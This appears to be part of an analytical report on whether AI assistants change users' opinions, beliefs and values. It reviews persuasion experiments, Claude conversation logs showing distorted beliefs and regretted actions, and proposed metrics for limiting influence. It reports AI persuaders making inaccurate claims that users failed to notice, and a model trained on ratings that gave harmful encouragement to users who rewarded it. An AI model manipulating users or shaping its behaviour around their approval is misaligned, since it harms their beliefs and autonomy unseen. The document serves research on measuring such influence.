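*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers set it to argue that social media is good in one group and that it is bad in the other. When someone argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to adopt the writer's position, so the researchers inserted hidden reminders of its assigned position throughout the text.

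In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's position affected both what people wrote, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The suggestions could have this effect without addressing the writer or being meant to convince anyone. Participants took the survey in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions lasted. The researchers also chose a strongly biased model to see how large the influence could be.

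*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites two further experiments, one on opinions and one on beliefs. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in debates 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic facts about its opponent. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Bob, the conspiracy theorist from the earlier example, might later be glad of such a conversation, and it need not have changed his values.

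*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and has the longest follow-up. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points, and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3.

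In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted these people again, and 2,782 of them answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people who had talked with the AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

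Little of the effect of a single conversation lasted, but that is limited reassurance because an assistant talks to its user repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repetition sustains the effect or compounds it. Their control group also talked to an AI, so the study can't detect changes caused merely by talking to one.

These results probably concern beliefs more than values. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted almost all of the difference in persuasion. The AI made about 37 claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Someone who hears 37 claims in favour of a policy may come to support it because of what they now believe about its effects.

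The study also gives a reason not to rely on users to report bad influence. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard false claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard true ones.

Researchers have studied values themselves much less. In the two experiments described at the start, Rahman and colleagues measured values and found only a brief shift, while Teng and colleagues found a longer-lasting shift, but in verdicts on particular cases.

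### Regret in real conversations

Records of ordinary use can cover far more people than an experiment, but they lack a comparison group. Sharma and colleagues searched their 1.5 million Claude conversations, from one week in December 2025, for signs that a distortion had actually happened, looking for users who acted on a false belief or expressed regret about something they had done. They found signs of distorted belief in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and of distorted action in about 270 (0.018 per cent), but no case of a distorted value judgement.

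The regret was mostly about actions. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent Claude's drafts to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and often regretted it at once because the words hadn't felt like their own. Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and went on believing it. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with signs of distorted belief, and well below average approval to those with signs of distorted action or value judgement.

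Finding no distorted value judgements in 1.5 million conversations is weak evidence about how often they occur. The method counts a case only if the user recognises the problem, returns to the same conversation and says so. Someone whose values had changed thoroughly would see no problem to report. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

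Trends over time are hard to interpret for a related reason. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

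A trial lasting months could track slow changes in people's values. Of the experiments described so far, Kirk and colleagues' trial had the longest exposure, with four weeks of weekday conversations, and it measured attachment and well-being. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up as late as ten months afterwards, but their conversations were brief. Neither study shows what a year with an assistant does to someone's values.

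### Which proposed measures could be computed today

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI may affect a person over time and give formulas for four of them. They leave open how to represent preferences, which distance measures to use, and where to set the limits.

Bounded influence, the cap on preference change described earlier, is the closest to $\Delta$. It limits the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, $\pi$, and under the baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

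$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. A developer could estimate this today for a group, using a randomised trial and a questionnaire. However, a distance between averages can miss changes in opposite directions. Suppose half the users start at 40 and move to 60, while the other half start at 60 and move to 40. The average stays at 50, and so does the whole spread of ratings, though every user has moved 20 points. Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed people in opposite directions like this. To detect it, a developer would have to record how far each person moved and compare those movements with the ones in the control group.

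Epistemic integrity requires that an AI not make people's factual errors worse on average. This is the easiest limit to check, at least for questions with known answers. Suppose Alice thinks the chance that her next cholesterol test will be too high is 0.6, but lowers it to 0.3 after a month of reassurance from the AI. If the test comes back too high, her Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, rises from 0.16 to 0.49. One forecast proves little, but an average over many questions and users would be informative. The average wouldn't detect a change in how much Alice cares about the test.

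Reflective endorsement depends on whether the person, looking back at the end of the period, would have preferred some readily available alternative. Researchers could already ask people this in a survey, but the survey would have the same weaknesses as later approval.

Inner coherence measures how much a person's layers of preference conflict. A researcher could ask Alice to rank three dinners by what she craves and again by what the person she wants to be would choose, then count the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. If she craves a burger most and a salad least, and her second ranking is the reverse of her first, all three pairs conflict. The measure is easy to compute once someone has decided which questions belong to which layer. But an assistant could also bring the conflicts to zero by soothing Alice until she no longer minds what she eats, so a good score doesn't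 show that it left her values alone.

The fifth limit, empowerment under uncertainty, is that the AI should protect a person's future options when it is unsure what they want. The proposal gives no formula for this. Researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly someone's actions affect which future states they can reach. They can do this in a small simulated world, but not for Alice, because nobody can list all the futures open to her.

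### What a reviewer could conclude

Suppose a randomised trial finds that an assistant lowered the importance users place on health by 8 points. If the trial was sound, a reviewer can conclude that the assistant caused the difference in those answers, over that period and for people like those in the trial. The result does not show whether the change was legitimate, since a trial of a good tutor would also find a change in values. It also does not show that training rewarded the assistant for the change. To investigate that, the developer could randomly assign users to versions of the assistant from before and after it was trained on user ratings. If only the later version moved people towards the values that were easiest to satisfy, the training would be the likely cause.

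A trial that finds no change in users' values may have been too insensitive to detect one. Suppose ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 200 users. The 95 per cent margin of error is then about 4 points either way, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,100 users in each group. A one-month trial would miss a shift of half a point a month, but that shift would add up to 30 points in five years if it continued and never faded.

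Averages can also hide harm to a few people. In one of Williams and colleagues' training experiments, the model gave harmful encouragement only to the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it. If an assistant shifted 2 per cent of its users by 40 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by only 0.8 points. A reviewer should ask for the largest effect the trial could have missed, and for separate results for vulnerable users chosen before the trial began.

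Without a test, the reviewer doesn't know whether the assistant changes people. High ratings, loyal users and a lack of complaints don't settle the question, because the soothed Alice would also rate the assistant highly, keep using it and not complain. The reviewer can still ask what the training rewarded and how much time people spend with the product. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an occasional translation tool might reasonably go without a trial, while an assistant that remembers its users and talks to them every day should have one. If the developer releases the assistant to everyone at once, it loses the people who could have shown how values develop without it.
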